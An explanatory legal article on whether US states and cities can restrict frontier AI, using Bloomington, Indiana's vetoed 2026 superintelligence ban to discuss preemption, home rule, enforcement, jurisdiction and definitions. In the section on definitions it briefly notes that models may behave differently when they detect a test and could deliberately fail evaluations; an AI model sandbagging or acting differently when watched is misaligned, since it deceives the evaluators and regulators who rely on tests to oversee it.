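# Can a State or City Legally Restrict the Development of Advanced AI?

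## Who has power over AI in the United States, and what could a state or city restrict?

In the United States, the national government, the fifty states and tens of thousands of local governments each have some power over artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general law on who may build the most capable AI systems, and states and cities have begun to act on their own. On November 4, 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of artificial superintelligence within the city limits. The term means a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though lawmakers define it in different ways. Bloomington's definition covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" that also improves itself autonomously, according to *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*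 (Sandweiss, 2026).

Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the measure on November 19. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, reported her reasons. She said that the ban could harm local research and investment, that the city might lack the legal authority to impose it, and that there was no evident way to enforce it without monitoring private digital activity. The council needs six of nine votes to override the veto and had its first chance on December 2.

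States, like cities, may lack the authority to restrict AI. Whether a restriction is legal depends on which government passes it and which activity it forbids.

### Congress, the states and the cities

Every federal law must rest on at least one power that the Constitution gives Congress, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* takes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morrison*. Most of these powers are listed in Article I, Section 8. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Enumerated Powers of the U.S. Constitution* (2006) counts eighteen there, including the powers to coin money, grant patents, declare war and regulate interstate and foreign commerce. The commerce power matters most for AI. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it nationwide is clearly doing interstate business, so Congress could almost certainly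 regulate it.

So far Congress has mostly chosen not to use its power over AI. A Congressional Research Service summary, which The Weaker Party's *From CRS* (2026) reposted in April, found no federal statute that creates broad authority over AI development or use, and none that prohibits AI. Congress also hasn't broadly barred states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026).

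Unlike the federal government, a state doesn't need a specific grant of power to legislate. It has the police power, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of the people in its territory. States use this power to punish street crime, run schools and zone land, although nothing in the federal Constitution authorizes them to do so. A state legislature can therefore use it to regulate AI, within the limits set by individual rights, the state's own constitution and federal law.

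The federal Constitution does not mention cities. A city has whatever powers its state gives it, often through home rule (a general grant of local lawmaking power, within limits the state sets). The Supreme Court has described local governments as "convenient agencies" of their states, and it used that description to decide part of a 1991 pesticide case, *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*. A federal statute preserved the right of a "State" to regulate pesticides. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), the Court read the word to include towns, because a state may exercise its powers through them. So a federal clause that mentions only states can sometimes protect a city's power to regulate, but it does not stop the state from limiting that power.

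### When federal law wins

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal treaties and federal laws "made in Pursuance thereof" the "supreme Law of the Land" (text reprinted in Justia's *Task of the Supreme Court Under the Clause*). State judges must follow them even when their own state's constitution conflicts with them. Because of the words "in Pursuance thereof", a federal statute outranks state law only if Congress had the power to pass it. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (Hickey and Adkins, 2023) notes that other parts of the Constitution forbid Congress to exceed its powers or to intrude improperly on state sovereignty.

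Lawyers use the word preemption for the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's law. It comes in three kinds.

- Express preemption occurs when the higher law contains words that displace the lower one. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this wording blocked state guidelines on fare advertising.
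- Field preemption occurs when the higher law occupies a whole subject and leaves no room even for local rules that agree with it. Arizona made it a state crime to break the federal rule that foreign nationals carry registration papers, and in 2012 the Court struck that provision down although it copied a federal duty.
- Conflict preemption occurs when the two laws cannot operate together. The Court's own illustration pairs a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8 percent, which would leave no avocado that a grower could lawfully sell.

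Conflict preemption also applies when a company could obey both laws but the state's law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a state-law claim that Honda was negligent in leaving out a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other passive restraints.

Whether federal law preempts a state law depends on what Congress intended. Where a state acts under its traditional police powers, courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". A state defending an AI law would certainly invoke this presumption, but it is not very dependable. Adkins and colleagues list many cases in which the Supreme Court found preemption without mentioning it. Preemption also requires a federal statute or a valid regulation under one; a bill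 or committee draft is not enough. The same terms apply between states and cities, where a state statute can preempt a city's ordinance.

### The activities a rule could reach

Small differences in what a state forbids can decide a preemption case. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 2019 the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining because the federal statute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over the milling, transfer, use and disposal of uranium, but not over mining on private land. AI has no comparable federal statute, but building an AI system also involves separate activities, and a ban can cover one without covering the others.

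Before there is any product, researchers devise methods, write code and run experiments, and they can do much of this wherever they have a computer and a connection to a larger one. Training takes computing on an industrial scale. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which a cluster of specialized chips adjusts repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. Because nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common figure is 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Laws usually also use a compute threshold to define a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

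Training is comparatively easy to regulate because the largest runs need a very large building and power supply, which an inspector can find. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second without pause would need about 32,000 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations. A hundred thousand such chips would need about four months.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a federal proposal from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Wilkins in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), developers would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, and the department would decide what counts as advanced.

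After training, a developer can release the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines, or keep them and sell access over the internet, which is commercial deployment. Restrictions are much easier to enforce when the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can turn away customers in a particular state, at least roughly, and can shut the service down if a court orders it to. Once the weights are public, copies sit on computers that the developer does not control, and an order against the developer won't retrieve them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would let the federal government intervene before release and would override state AI laws.

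Use is what people then do with a model, and much existing state and local law applies to it. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that forty-one states passed 107 laws on AI in 2024. Twenty-two states, for instance, barred the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Cities also regulate use. Portland, Oregon, for example, restricts facial recognition by private businesses in places open to the public.

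Where data centers can be built is a matter of land-use law, which states and their local governments have long controlled, and a local rule on it doesn't have to mention AI. In Illinois, the City of Aurora's *Aurora Responsible Data Center Ordinance* (2026) uses measures of power and water use, greenhouse gases and noise.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal control is strongest for model development and much weaker for use. Developing a model costs an enormous amount up front and little for each further customer, and the product is much the same in every state, so conflicting state rules would be wasteful. Uses such as mortgage screening and self-driving cars fall into areas where states have experience and local differences do less damage. Their argument is about what Congress should do. Under current law, a state may regulate development too, unless a federal rule prevents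 it. But some in Congress seem to hold a similar view. A bipartisan federal bill that WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, discussed in June would leave intact state laws on "post-deployment activities", a category that includes deployment itself, distribution and offering as well as use. If Congress drew the line there, a state rule about selling a model might survive even though a rule about training the same model would not.

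### One developer, three states

Suppose a frontier developer has its offices and research staff in California, trains its models on a cluster in Texas, and sells access to a hospital in Bloomington, Indiana. Congress could regulate every part of this business through its power over interstate commerce, while the states and cities have narrower authority.

| Activity | Where it happens | Who has the most direct hold |
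|---|---|---|
| Research | California | California, over the offices and staff |
| Training | Texas, on instructions from California | Texas, over the cluster; California, less certainly, over the people who direct the run |
| Siting of the data center | Texas | Texas and the local government there, through land, power and permits |
| Release of weights | Posted from California, available everywhere | California, over the act of posting; other states, over what people do with copies inside their borders |
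| Commercial deployment | Servers in Texas, customer in Indiana | Indiana, over offers to its residents; Texas, over the servers |
| Use | Bloomington | Indiana, and Bloomington as far as Indiana allows |

No state controls every stage of developing and selling an AI model. Texas could stop the training run, but the developer could then rent a cluster elsewhere without moving its researchers. Indiana could close its market, but the model would still exist. Closing the market would address bad medical advice to patients in Indiana, but it would do little to protect people there from a system that escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic.

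California probably has the strongest position, because its courts have jurisdiction over the company and its staff. It is less clear how far California may use that position to govern a training run in Texas or a sale in Indiana. Courts decide this under the dormant Commerce Clause, the rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not legislated.

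Bloomington has the least power over AI. If a nurse in the city types a question and a server in Texas computes the answer, it isn't obvious that anyone has deployed AI within the city limits. An ordinance that forbids deployment there would have to define whether this counts.

### Three example rules

Three simplified rules cover most of the legal ground, and their names keep the same meaning throughout.

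- Training ban: a state forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations on its territory.
- Sales ban: a state forbids anyone to offer its residents a model that took more than 10^27 operations to train, wherever the developer built it.
- City ban: a city forbids anyone to deploy artificial superintelligence within its limits.

Texas is the state whose training ban would restrict the California developer. The ban would apply only inside Texas, and officials could check compliance from chips and power bills, although a developer might split one training run between clusters on either side of the state line and stay under the limit in each. A sales ban in Indiana would use the same threshold but put pressure on a decision made outside the state. The developer would have to give up its Indiana customers, keep a smaller model for them, or hold all its models under the threshold.

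The city ban, modeled on Bloomington's ordinance, covers systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, so someone has to judge whether a given system does. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who introduced the ordinance, told the council that such a system "hasn't yet arrived" and that the ban does not affect the tools that local businesses and Indiana University use. Askins notes that the ban's technical boundaries remain unsettled, so researchers and investors have to decide how far to trust Rollo's assurance.

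A restriction must clear every hurdle below that applies to it, and failing even one can defeat it.

- It has to be binding law, such as a statute or a city ordinance. A resolution only states an opinion or directs the government's own staff.
- If a city passes it, the state must have given the city that power and must not have overridden the ordinance.
- No valid federal law, present or future, may preempt it.
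- It may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly.
- It may not violate the First Amendment, to the extent that building or releasing a model counts as speech.
- It may not intrude on federal control of foreign affairs and national security, regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against that government or its contractors.

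## When is a vote against superintelligence a law, and when is it only a statement?

In 2026 the Bloomington city council voted twice against AI that could surpass people. In June it asked the federal government to halt work on such AI, in a resolution that placed no duty on any company. In November it passed an ordinance that allowed the city to penalize offenders, and Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it.

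### What makes a measure binding

A binding measure needs an operative prohibition, which is a sentence that forbids people outside the legislature from doing something. "No person may deploy superintelligence" is an operative prohibition, while "we urge Congress to consider a pause" is only a statement. An operative prohibition is law if the body that passes it has the power to do so. But it will have little effect without a definition that can be applied to real systems, a penalty for violations, and an enforcer with authority over the violator.

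| Measure | Prohibition | Definition | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | None for outsiders; may instruct the government's own staff | Not needed | None | None |
| Advisory ballot question | None; records the voters' opinion | Not needed | None | None |
| City ordinance | Yes, within the powers the state gives the city | Needed | Usually a modest fine | City lawyers, in state court |
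| State statute | Yes, across the state | Needed | Large civil penalties, court orders, sometimes prison | Attorney general, an agency or prosecutors |
| Binding initiative | Yes, with the force of a statute or ordinance | Needed, and often hard to correct later | As for a statute or ordinance | As for a statute or ordinance |

In 2016, Californians voted on Proposition 59, an advisory question on whether officials should work to overturn *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's decision on corporate political spending. A majority said yes, but the vote didn't change anyone's legal duties. With a binding initiative, voters enact the law themselves. About half the states allow this statewide, though Indiana does not. California's legislature generally can't amend a statute that voters passed unless the voters agree or the initiative permits it, so a bad definition of superintelligence could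 last a long time there.

The training ban and the sales ban each contain a prohibition and a threshold of 10^27 operations, which an inspector could check against a developer's records. A legislature would still have to add a penalty and name an enforcer. The city ban also needs a workable definition.

### Two resolutions in Bloomington

Dave Rollo, the councilmember who sponsored the 2026 ban, first proposed a resolution in the summer of 2023. It called for a federal moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, until someone could guarantee its alignment with human values. A memo from the Bloomington Common Council's office, *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, said the measure would "express the Council's position" and that Rollo expected no direct cost to the city.

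Indiana University objected anyway. According to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*, councilmembers learned roughly six hours before the meeting that the university was worried about its technology research funding. The university did not specify how the resolution would affect that funding. John Fernandez, a former mayor who worked for a local business group, wrote to Rollo, "Not sure this resolution sends a very good message." Councilmember Steve Volan doubted that the state would listen to the city when its own flagship university disagreed. After an hour of debate, Rollo saw that he probably lacked a majority and withdrew the resolution. The opponents were worried about how funders and investors would read it, and nobody at the meeting seems to have thought it would restrict the university's research.

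On June 10, 2026, the Bloomington Common Council voted 9–0 to adopt a similar text, Resolution 2026-10, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The council urged federal representatives to impose a moratorium on AGI development unless there is a guarantee that AGI poses no extinction risk. It also asked them to seek international agreements, and called on other local governments to help raise awareness. The only order in the resolution is for the city clerk to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president. The City of Bloomington (2026) record of the vote lists no change to the city code.

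There is almost no constitutional ground for challenging the Bloomington resolution. Federal law doesn't preempt it, because it only makes a request to Congress and sets no local rule. It doesn't burden interstate commerce, because no company has to change anything. The First Amendment restricts what a government may do to private speakers but leaves it free to express its own opinions. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a Utah city choose which donated monuments to put in its park because the city was speaking for itself. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), the Court held that an elected board did not violate a member's free speech rights by censuring him in a resolution. A developer would also have trouble getting a court to hear its challenge, since it could show no injury.

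The protection has limits. Officials may not use threats of official punishment to pressure companies into suppressing speech, and a court could examine the practical effects of an instruction to city staff to boycott AI companies. Resolution 2026-10 neither makes such threats nor orders a boycott.

A resolution can still prepare the way for a law. In March 2026 the same council passed one calling for more oversight of the city's automated license plate readers, according to *Bloomington City Council passes Flock limits resolution, delays considering housing ordinance* (Indiana Daily Student, 2026). In October the council voted 7–0 to ban such readers, according to *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers* (Askins, 2026). The AI measures followed the same path in under five months, but their target was harder to control, because the city had a contract for the cameras and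 has no comparable hold over a frontier developer in California.

### Ordinance 2026-29

Two of the Bloomington Common Council's nine members were absent when it passed the ban. The ordinance lets the city seek civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The local broadcaster described the ban as a temporary safety measure, adopted because there is no state or federal legislation on advanced AI. If no such legislation exists, it's unclear what a prosecutor could charge, so the civil penalties probably matter more.

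The most detailed account of the other terms is also the least reliable. Sputnik's *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state news agency, put the fine at $2,500 for each day of violation. It also reported that the ordinance applies to people outside Bloomington if their conduct contributes to the activity of an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) on local networks. But Sputnik wrongly reported that the city had banned AI in every form. It also reported that the ordinance would become law if the mayor left it unsigned for 20 days, whereas in Indiana an ordinance that a mayor leaves unsigned for ten days counts as vetoed. Sputnik may also have worked from a draft. The council adopted several amendments before the final vote, partly to narrow the ban and to answer concerns about ordinary users.

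Smith (2026), in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It*, wrote on a conservative news site that the ban includes access through browsers and apps. According to Life.ru's *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news report, it does not affect ordinary users of AI tools. Both accounts can be correct if the ban applies to the company that offers access and not to the person who uses it. On that reading, a developer with servers in Texas could violate the ban by serving a hospital in Bloomington, but a nurse who used the system there would not.

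WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) printed the mayor's veto statement. Thomson accepted that increasingly autonomous AI carries risks that deserve serious consideration, but she objected that her staff would have to enforce the ordinance and that she could not see how they would identify a violation. She called monitoring private digital activity "especially troubling", given the city's recent work against government surveillance. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said. She appears to have approved the June resolution, so she may have been willing to endorse the principle.

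To override a veto in Indiana, a council needs a two-thirds vote at its first meeting after the mayor's ten days run out, in this case on December 2. Seven members had voted for the ban and an override needed six votes, so supporters could lose one of the seven and still succeed without either absent member. The council's record on overrides is mixed. In 2024 it overrode Thomson on a resolution against a water pipeline and, by 9–0, on one calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, as The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council overrides mayor’s veto of resolution on Gaza* reported. In July 2026 it split 4–4 on overriding the veto of a plan to close part of a downtown street to cars for over seven months a year, so the plan failed, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*.

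As of December 5, reports of what the council did on December 2 were not readily available. Unless six members voted to override, the veto stands and Rollo will need a new ordinance. He may prefer one, since he told Askins on the day of the veto that he was optimistic about finding a version the mayor could sign.

### A definition that someone could apply

To apply Bloomington's definition to a particular model, an official would need to know which abilities count, how large a lead qualifies as "vastly outperforming any human", and who measures it. A model might outperform every mathematician and still fail at planning an office move. Rollo has described the target as a system that outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive fields, which allows some failures but doesn't specify how many.

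Self-improvement is no easier to define. Rollo's description requires that the system improve its own underlying technology without continuous human supervision. If a model writes most of the code for its successor while an engineer reads a summary each morning, a company would say the supervision is continuous, and nothing in the definition clearly shows that the company would be wrong.

Legislators have handled similar problems by regulating something easier to observe. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular guns and physical features, and it defined a large magazine as one that held more than ten rounds. These criteria were easy to check, but gun makers redesigned their rifles to fall outside the list. A city or state that wanted an enforceable AI rule would have to accept some mismatch between the danger it wants to prevent and what it measures.

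It could use a compute threshold, as the sales ban does. Developers know roughly how much computing they have used, and large runs leave records. But a threshold covers harmless models that took a lot of computing and misses dangerous ones that took little, and it will miss more of the dangerous ones as training methods become more efficient.

It could instead name a set of tests, a passing score and a laboratory to run them. This is closer to the real concern, but a system that deliberately failed the tests would be legal, and the council noted in its June resolution that models behave differently when they detect a test.

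A small government's most practical option is probably to require developers to classify their own models. Any company that offers a model above some compute threshold would have to certify, with its test results, that the model doesn't meet the law's definition of superintelligence. Officials could then punish a company for a missing or knowingly false certificate without measuring intelligence themselves. They would still need expertise to spot a false one. The definition would also have to be clear enough for companies to certify against, because a court can strike down a law so vague that people can't tell what it forbids.

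For now, the uncertainty may protect the ban from lawsuits as much as it weakens it. A company that agrees with Rollo that no such system exists yet can point to little harm from the ban, and in federal court it would usually need to show a credible threat of enforcement to challenge the law. So a ban on a future technology could stay in the city code for years without a judge ruling on it.

### Could the council make its ban hard to repeal?

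Sputnik reported that repeal would require a scientific consensus that AI use is 99.9999 percent safe and agreement from 95 percent of residents. These conditions look like numerical versions of those in a 2025 open letter that the council cited in June. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

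It is unclear whether the amendments kept these conditions. Sputnik published after the final vote but may have used the earlier text. WBIW also described the measure as temporary, which fits poorly with conditions that hardly any city could meet, since the ban would stay if one in twenty residents objected.

Even if they survived, they probably wouldn't bind a later council. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." The Supreme Court later applied this rule to an 1846 Ohio statute that had "permanently" established a county seat in Canfield. The legislature moved the seat to Youngstown in 1874, and the Court allowed it because the later legislature had the same power over the question as the earlier one. Otherwise, a majority that won one election could control the subject indefinitely, whatever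 later voters wanted. A future Bloomington council could therefore repeal the ban, along with the 95 percent clause, through the ordinary process.

The rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors has exceptions. A legislature can bind them by making a contract, and in *Fletcher* itself the Court protected buyers of land that Georgia had granted and then tried to take back. A state constitution can also bind later legislatures, which is why California's rule on voter initiatives works. The Bloomington ordinance is neither a contract nor a higher law, so neither exception applies.

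The council could lawfully make the ban expire once conditions on safety and public support were met. A ban that expired when a named body certified superintelligence as safe would leave later councils free to repeal it sooner. The conditions would still need to be more precise. A failure rate of one in a million per question answered is very different from one in a million per year of operation, and Sputnik's account doesn't identify who would declare a scientific consensus.

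### Finding a violation and taking it to court

Thomson's worry about surveillance is strongest where someone runs a downloaded model privately. Officials would be unlikely to notice a system on a rented server or in a locked office unless they monitored networks or searched machines. Commercial services are easier to detect because a company that sells access has to tell customers what it is selling, and a city employee could open an account and check whether the company accepts a Bloomington address. Whistleblowers and complaints from competitors would help, and once the city had sued, it could demand documents. If the amended ban covers only commercial distribution and deployment, the city could probably detect the most important violations without watching residents, though it would then have to prove that the product met the definition.

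A data center is much easier to police because it is a building inside the city that cannot be moved. Aurora, Illinois, requires data centers to report operating data every year. Violations can bring fines of up to $1,000 a day per occurrence, plus any corrective action a court thinks appropriate. Aurora's fine is lower than Bloomington's.

To penalize the California developer, Bloomington would have to sue, most likely in an Indiana state court, and that court would need personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the company. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits this authority. A company can face almost any suit in a state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, it generally must have directed business at the state, and the suit must arise from or relate to that business. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme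 Court let people in Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in their own states over crashes there, although Ford had first sold the cars in other states. The state courts had jurisdiction because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states.

A developer that knowingly sells subscriptions to a hospital in Bloomington is in a weaker position than Ford, because the sale itself is the alleged violation, and an Indiana court could very likely hear the case. Open weights are a harder case, because a developer that posts a model from California for the whole world may never have aimed anything at Indiana, even if a stranger runs the model in Bloomington. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Court held that New Jersey could not hear an injured worker's suit against an English manufacturer whose machine had reached the state through an American distributor, though the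 justices couldn't agree on a single rationale. The ordinance reportedly covers anyone whose conduct contributes to an agent's activity on local networks, so this difficulty would arise often. Even where a court has authority over a company, that doesn't give the city power to regulate conduct beyond its borders.

If the city won, a full year of violations at $2,500 a day would cost the developer $912,500. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 48 minutes. If each customer counted as a separate violation, a thousand customers would raise the fine to $2.5 million a day, but state law caps what Indiana cities can charge, and a judge might not accept that way of counting. Collecting the money could also be difficult if the company had no assets in Indiana, because a California court might treat the fine as a penal judgment, which states need not enforce for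 one another.

A court order to stop serving Bloomington would matter more, because defying it would put the company in contempt of court. A fine of $2,500 a day is a serious sum for a hospital or a local start-up that deployed someone else's model, so if the ban covers such businesses, the fine would deter them more than the developers Rollo is worried about. This gives some support to Thomson's concern about local investment, although Rollo is probably right that none of these businesses has a superintelligent system today.

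### A local ban as a message to other governments

Rollo's side can answer much of this by pointing to the ban's purpose, which is to prompt other governments to act. Sandweiss reported that purpose, while noting that people had mocked the ban. WBIW reported that local leaders hoped other cities and higher legislatures would set similar standards. Cities have tried this before, most famously in the 1980s, when many declared themselves nuclear-free zones. If the goal is persuasion, it matters less that the fine would hardly bother a large developer.

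But the council had already called on other local governments in June, without the ordinance's legal risk. The ordinance adds a text that others can copy and shows that elected officials were willing to attach a penalty. It also attracted attention, including from two Russian news outlets, one of which reported that the city had banned all AI. It is hard to predict whether any of this will change policy elsewhere. California's legislature passed a resolution in 2018 endorsing a set of AI principles, including one on the ethical purposes of superintelligence, but the state did not enact binding safety duties for frontier developers until 2025. Many events in between could explain that law better than the resolution does.

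Sending a message can also provoke a hostile response. During the 2024 pipeline dispute, councilmember Sydney Zulich at first hesitated to support even a resolution because she feared it would make Bloomington a target for the state legislature, according to The B Square Bulletin's *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*. An ordinance gives the legislature more reason to respond and opponents something to challenge in court. A ruling against Bloomington could discourage the cities that Rollo hopes will follow.

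## What can a city do if its own state objects?

A city has almost no defense once its state passes a clear statute against its ordinance. Indiana's legislature could end a ban like Bloomington's with one sentence barring local governments from regulating AI. Even without such a statute, the city still has to show that it had the power to pass the ordinance. Mayor Thomson raised that issue in her veto, and it would also apply to any revised version.

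### Dillon's Rule and home rule

In the nineteenth century, American courts came to read city powers narrowly. John Forrest Dillon, an Iowa judge, gave the best-known statement of this approach in an 1868 opinion and later in a treatise. Under Dillon's Rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that an express grant fairly implies, and those indispensable to the city's declared purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the city. A city under this rule would need a state statute that authorized it to ban superintelligence. It would probably have to rely on a general grant of power over public safety, and a judge would have to read that grant generously.

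A city with home rule, by contrast, needs no specific permission to legislate on its own affairs. Some states, including California, put home rule in their constitutions, which gives cities some protection from the legislature. In Indiana, home rule is "purely a statutory matter", according to Diller (2017) in *Indiana*, a memo for a legal project on preemption. The legislature can therefore narrow it by an ordinary vote. Diller called Indiana a "weak home-rule state" and wrote that the legislature's power to preempt local law "appears absolute".

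The federal Constitution rarely helps a city against its own state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state could enlarge, shrink or abolish its cities as it pleased, even if the residents objected. A state still may not violate city residents' rights, but nobody has a federal right to have their city regulate AI.

### The powers Indiana gives its cities

Indiana's legislature passed its Home Rule Act in 1980. The act, which appears in the Indiana Code as *Home Rule* (2011), states the three parts of Dillon's Rule and abolishes it. Section 3 requires courts to resolve any doubt about a city's power in the city's favor. Section 4 gives a city every power "necessary or desirable in the conduct of its affairs", even if no statute lists it. Bloomington therefore doesn't need a statute that mentions AI.

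Section 5 limits this power. A city may not use a power that the state constitution or a statute expressly denies it, or that a statute expressly gives to someone else. No Indiana statute appears to deny cities power over AI by name. But state law gives Indiana University's trustees the power to run it, so the city would probably have trouble applying a ban to the university's own systems, even if the ordinance covered them.

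Under section 6, a city that uses a power no statute describes must normally adopt an ordinance prescribing how it will use that power. A state help page, *I hear talk of Home Rule*, calls this a home rule ordinance. Ordinance 2026-29 at least took the right form. Section 7 lets state agencies review a city's decisions only as far as a statute provides, so an Indiana official who objected to the ban could not cancel it without statutory authority.

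### The powers Indiana withholds

Section 8, titled *Powers specifically withheld* in the Indiana Code, lists what cities may not do. The version current to 2024 rules out several ways of enforcing a ban on superintelligence. A city can't prescribe imprisonment. It can't impose a tax without express permission, and a license fee may only reflect the cost of administering the license, so Bloomington could not price developers out of the city. It also can't set the law governing lawsuits between private persons, which would probably stop it from letting residents sue a developer for violating the ban.

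Fines may not exceed $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for each later one. The $2,500 a day that Sputnik reported for Bloomington matches the lower cap. If the council had chosen the maximum and a court treated each day as a new violation, a developer would owe about $2.7 million for a full year. That is roughly three times the yearly total at $2,500 a day, but still very little for a large company.

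A city also may not set a penalty for conduct that a state statute already makes a crime or an infraction. The two remedies that WBIW reported, civil penalties and referral to the county prosecutor, would therefore rarely both be available for one act, because the city's penalty would probably be invalid if a prosecutor could charge the conduct under state law.

The limit on regulating "conduct that is regulated by a state agency" is the hardest to apply. Among Indiana's AI laws, the law firm Orrick lists a right, effective in January 2026, to opt out of some fully automated processing of personal data, and a security review for foreign students before state universities admit them to AI programs. Neither deals with deploying superintelligence. But the limit depends on whether an agency regulates the conduct, and state agencies already regulate much of what an AI system might do. A Bloomington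 hospital that used a superintelligent system to dispense drugs could argue that the city may not regulate dispensing because the state already does. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot would have a weaker argument.

The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Home Rule* notes that Indiana has added many more restrictions this century. One of the newest is in the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1150* (2026), which the governor signed on February 24, according to BillSponsor's *Indiana House Bill 1150* (2026). Since March 15, no Indiana city or county may require a building's owner, tenant or utility to report how much electricity, gas or water the building uses. The act doesn't mention AI, but power use is one of the easiest ways to notice a large training run. An Indiana city that wanted to copy Aurora's annual reporting for data centers would have to leave out power and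 water use or make those reports voluntary.

### Is superintelligence a local affair?

A court could avoid most of these details by deciding that the subject is not local. The Home Rule Act's stated policy is to give cities the powers they need "as to local affairs". Diller cites *Mance*, a 1995 Indiana Court of Appeals decision, for the view that the presumption in favor of local power does not apply "where affairs of statewide concern are involved".

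Dave Rollo's case for the ban makes it harder to defend as a local matter. He told Askins that superintelligent AI is "a deadly risk for everyone". If he is right, the danger to Bloomington is the same as the danger to Indianapolis or Tokyo, and a judge could reasonably ask what is local about it. The city's best reply is that a danger can be local even if other places share it. Cities adopt fire codes even though fires happen everywhere. The comparison is imperfect, because a fire code prevents fires in the city that adopts it, while a superintelligent system deployed elsewhere could harm Bloomington just as badly. The city would do better to defend the ban as a rule on services offered to its residents, meant to prevent local harms such as fraud or failures at the hospital.

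Section 9 confines a city's power to its boundaries unless a statute expressly extends it. A rule for companies that sell to customers in Bloomington might fit within this limit. Sputnik reported a broader rule, covering anyone elsewhere whose conduct contributes to an AI agent's activity on local networks, which very likely would exceed it.

A state law might override even a well-drafted city ban without mentioning cities. Indiana courts sometimes infer that the legislature meant to regulate a subject exclusively. In *City of Fort Wayne v. Kotsopoulos* (1999), which Diller also cites, the Court of Appeals held that state statutes on alcohol sales overrode a city's ordinance on transient merchants. If Indiana enacted a detailed code for frontier developers, a court might likewise hold that it overrode a city's ban.

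### How Indiana stopped a plastic bag ban

Indiana has already blocked a local rule in Bloomington this way. In 2014, a residents' group began working with city leaders on an ordinance to phase out plastic shopping bags, according to Brackney's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*. The state banned local regulation of plastic bags before the city could adopt it. Legislators introduced House Bill 1053 in January 2016, and the Senate approved it 38 to 12 in February, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill Banning Local Regulations On Plastic Bags* (2016). Governor Mike Pence signed the bill on March 23, and it took effect immediately, according to the National Law Review's *States Move to Enact Laws to Prevent Local Plastic Bag Bans* (2016).

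The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1053* (2016) forbids local governments to regulate the manufacture, distribution, sale, use or disposal of "auxiliary containers", which include bags, boxes, cups and bottles, or to impose fees or taxes on them. Cities have little room to work around the law, though they may still run recycling programs and set rules for events that they organize, sponsor or permit on their own property. The law remains in the Indiana Code (*Ind. Code § 36-1-3-8.6*, 2026). A legislator who wanted to stop local AI rules could copy most of it and replace "auxiliary container" with "artificial intelligence system".

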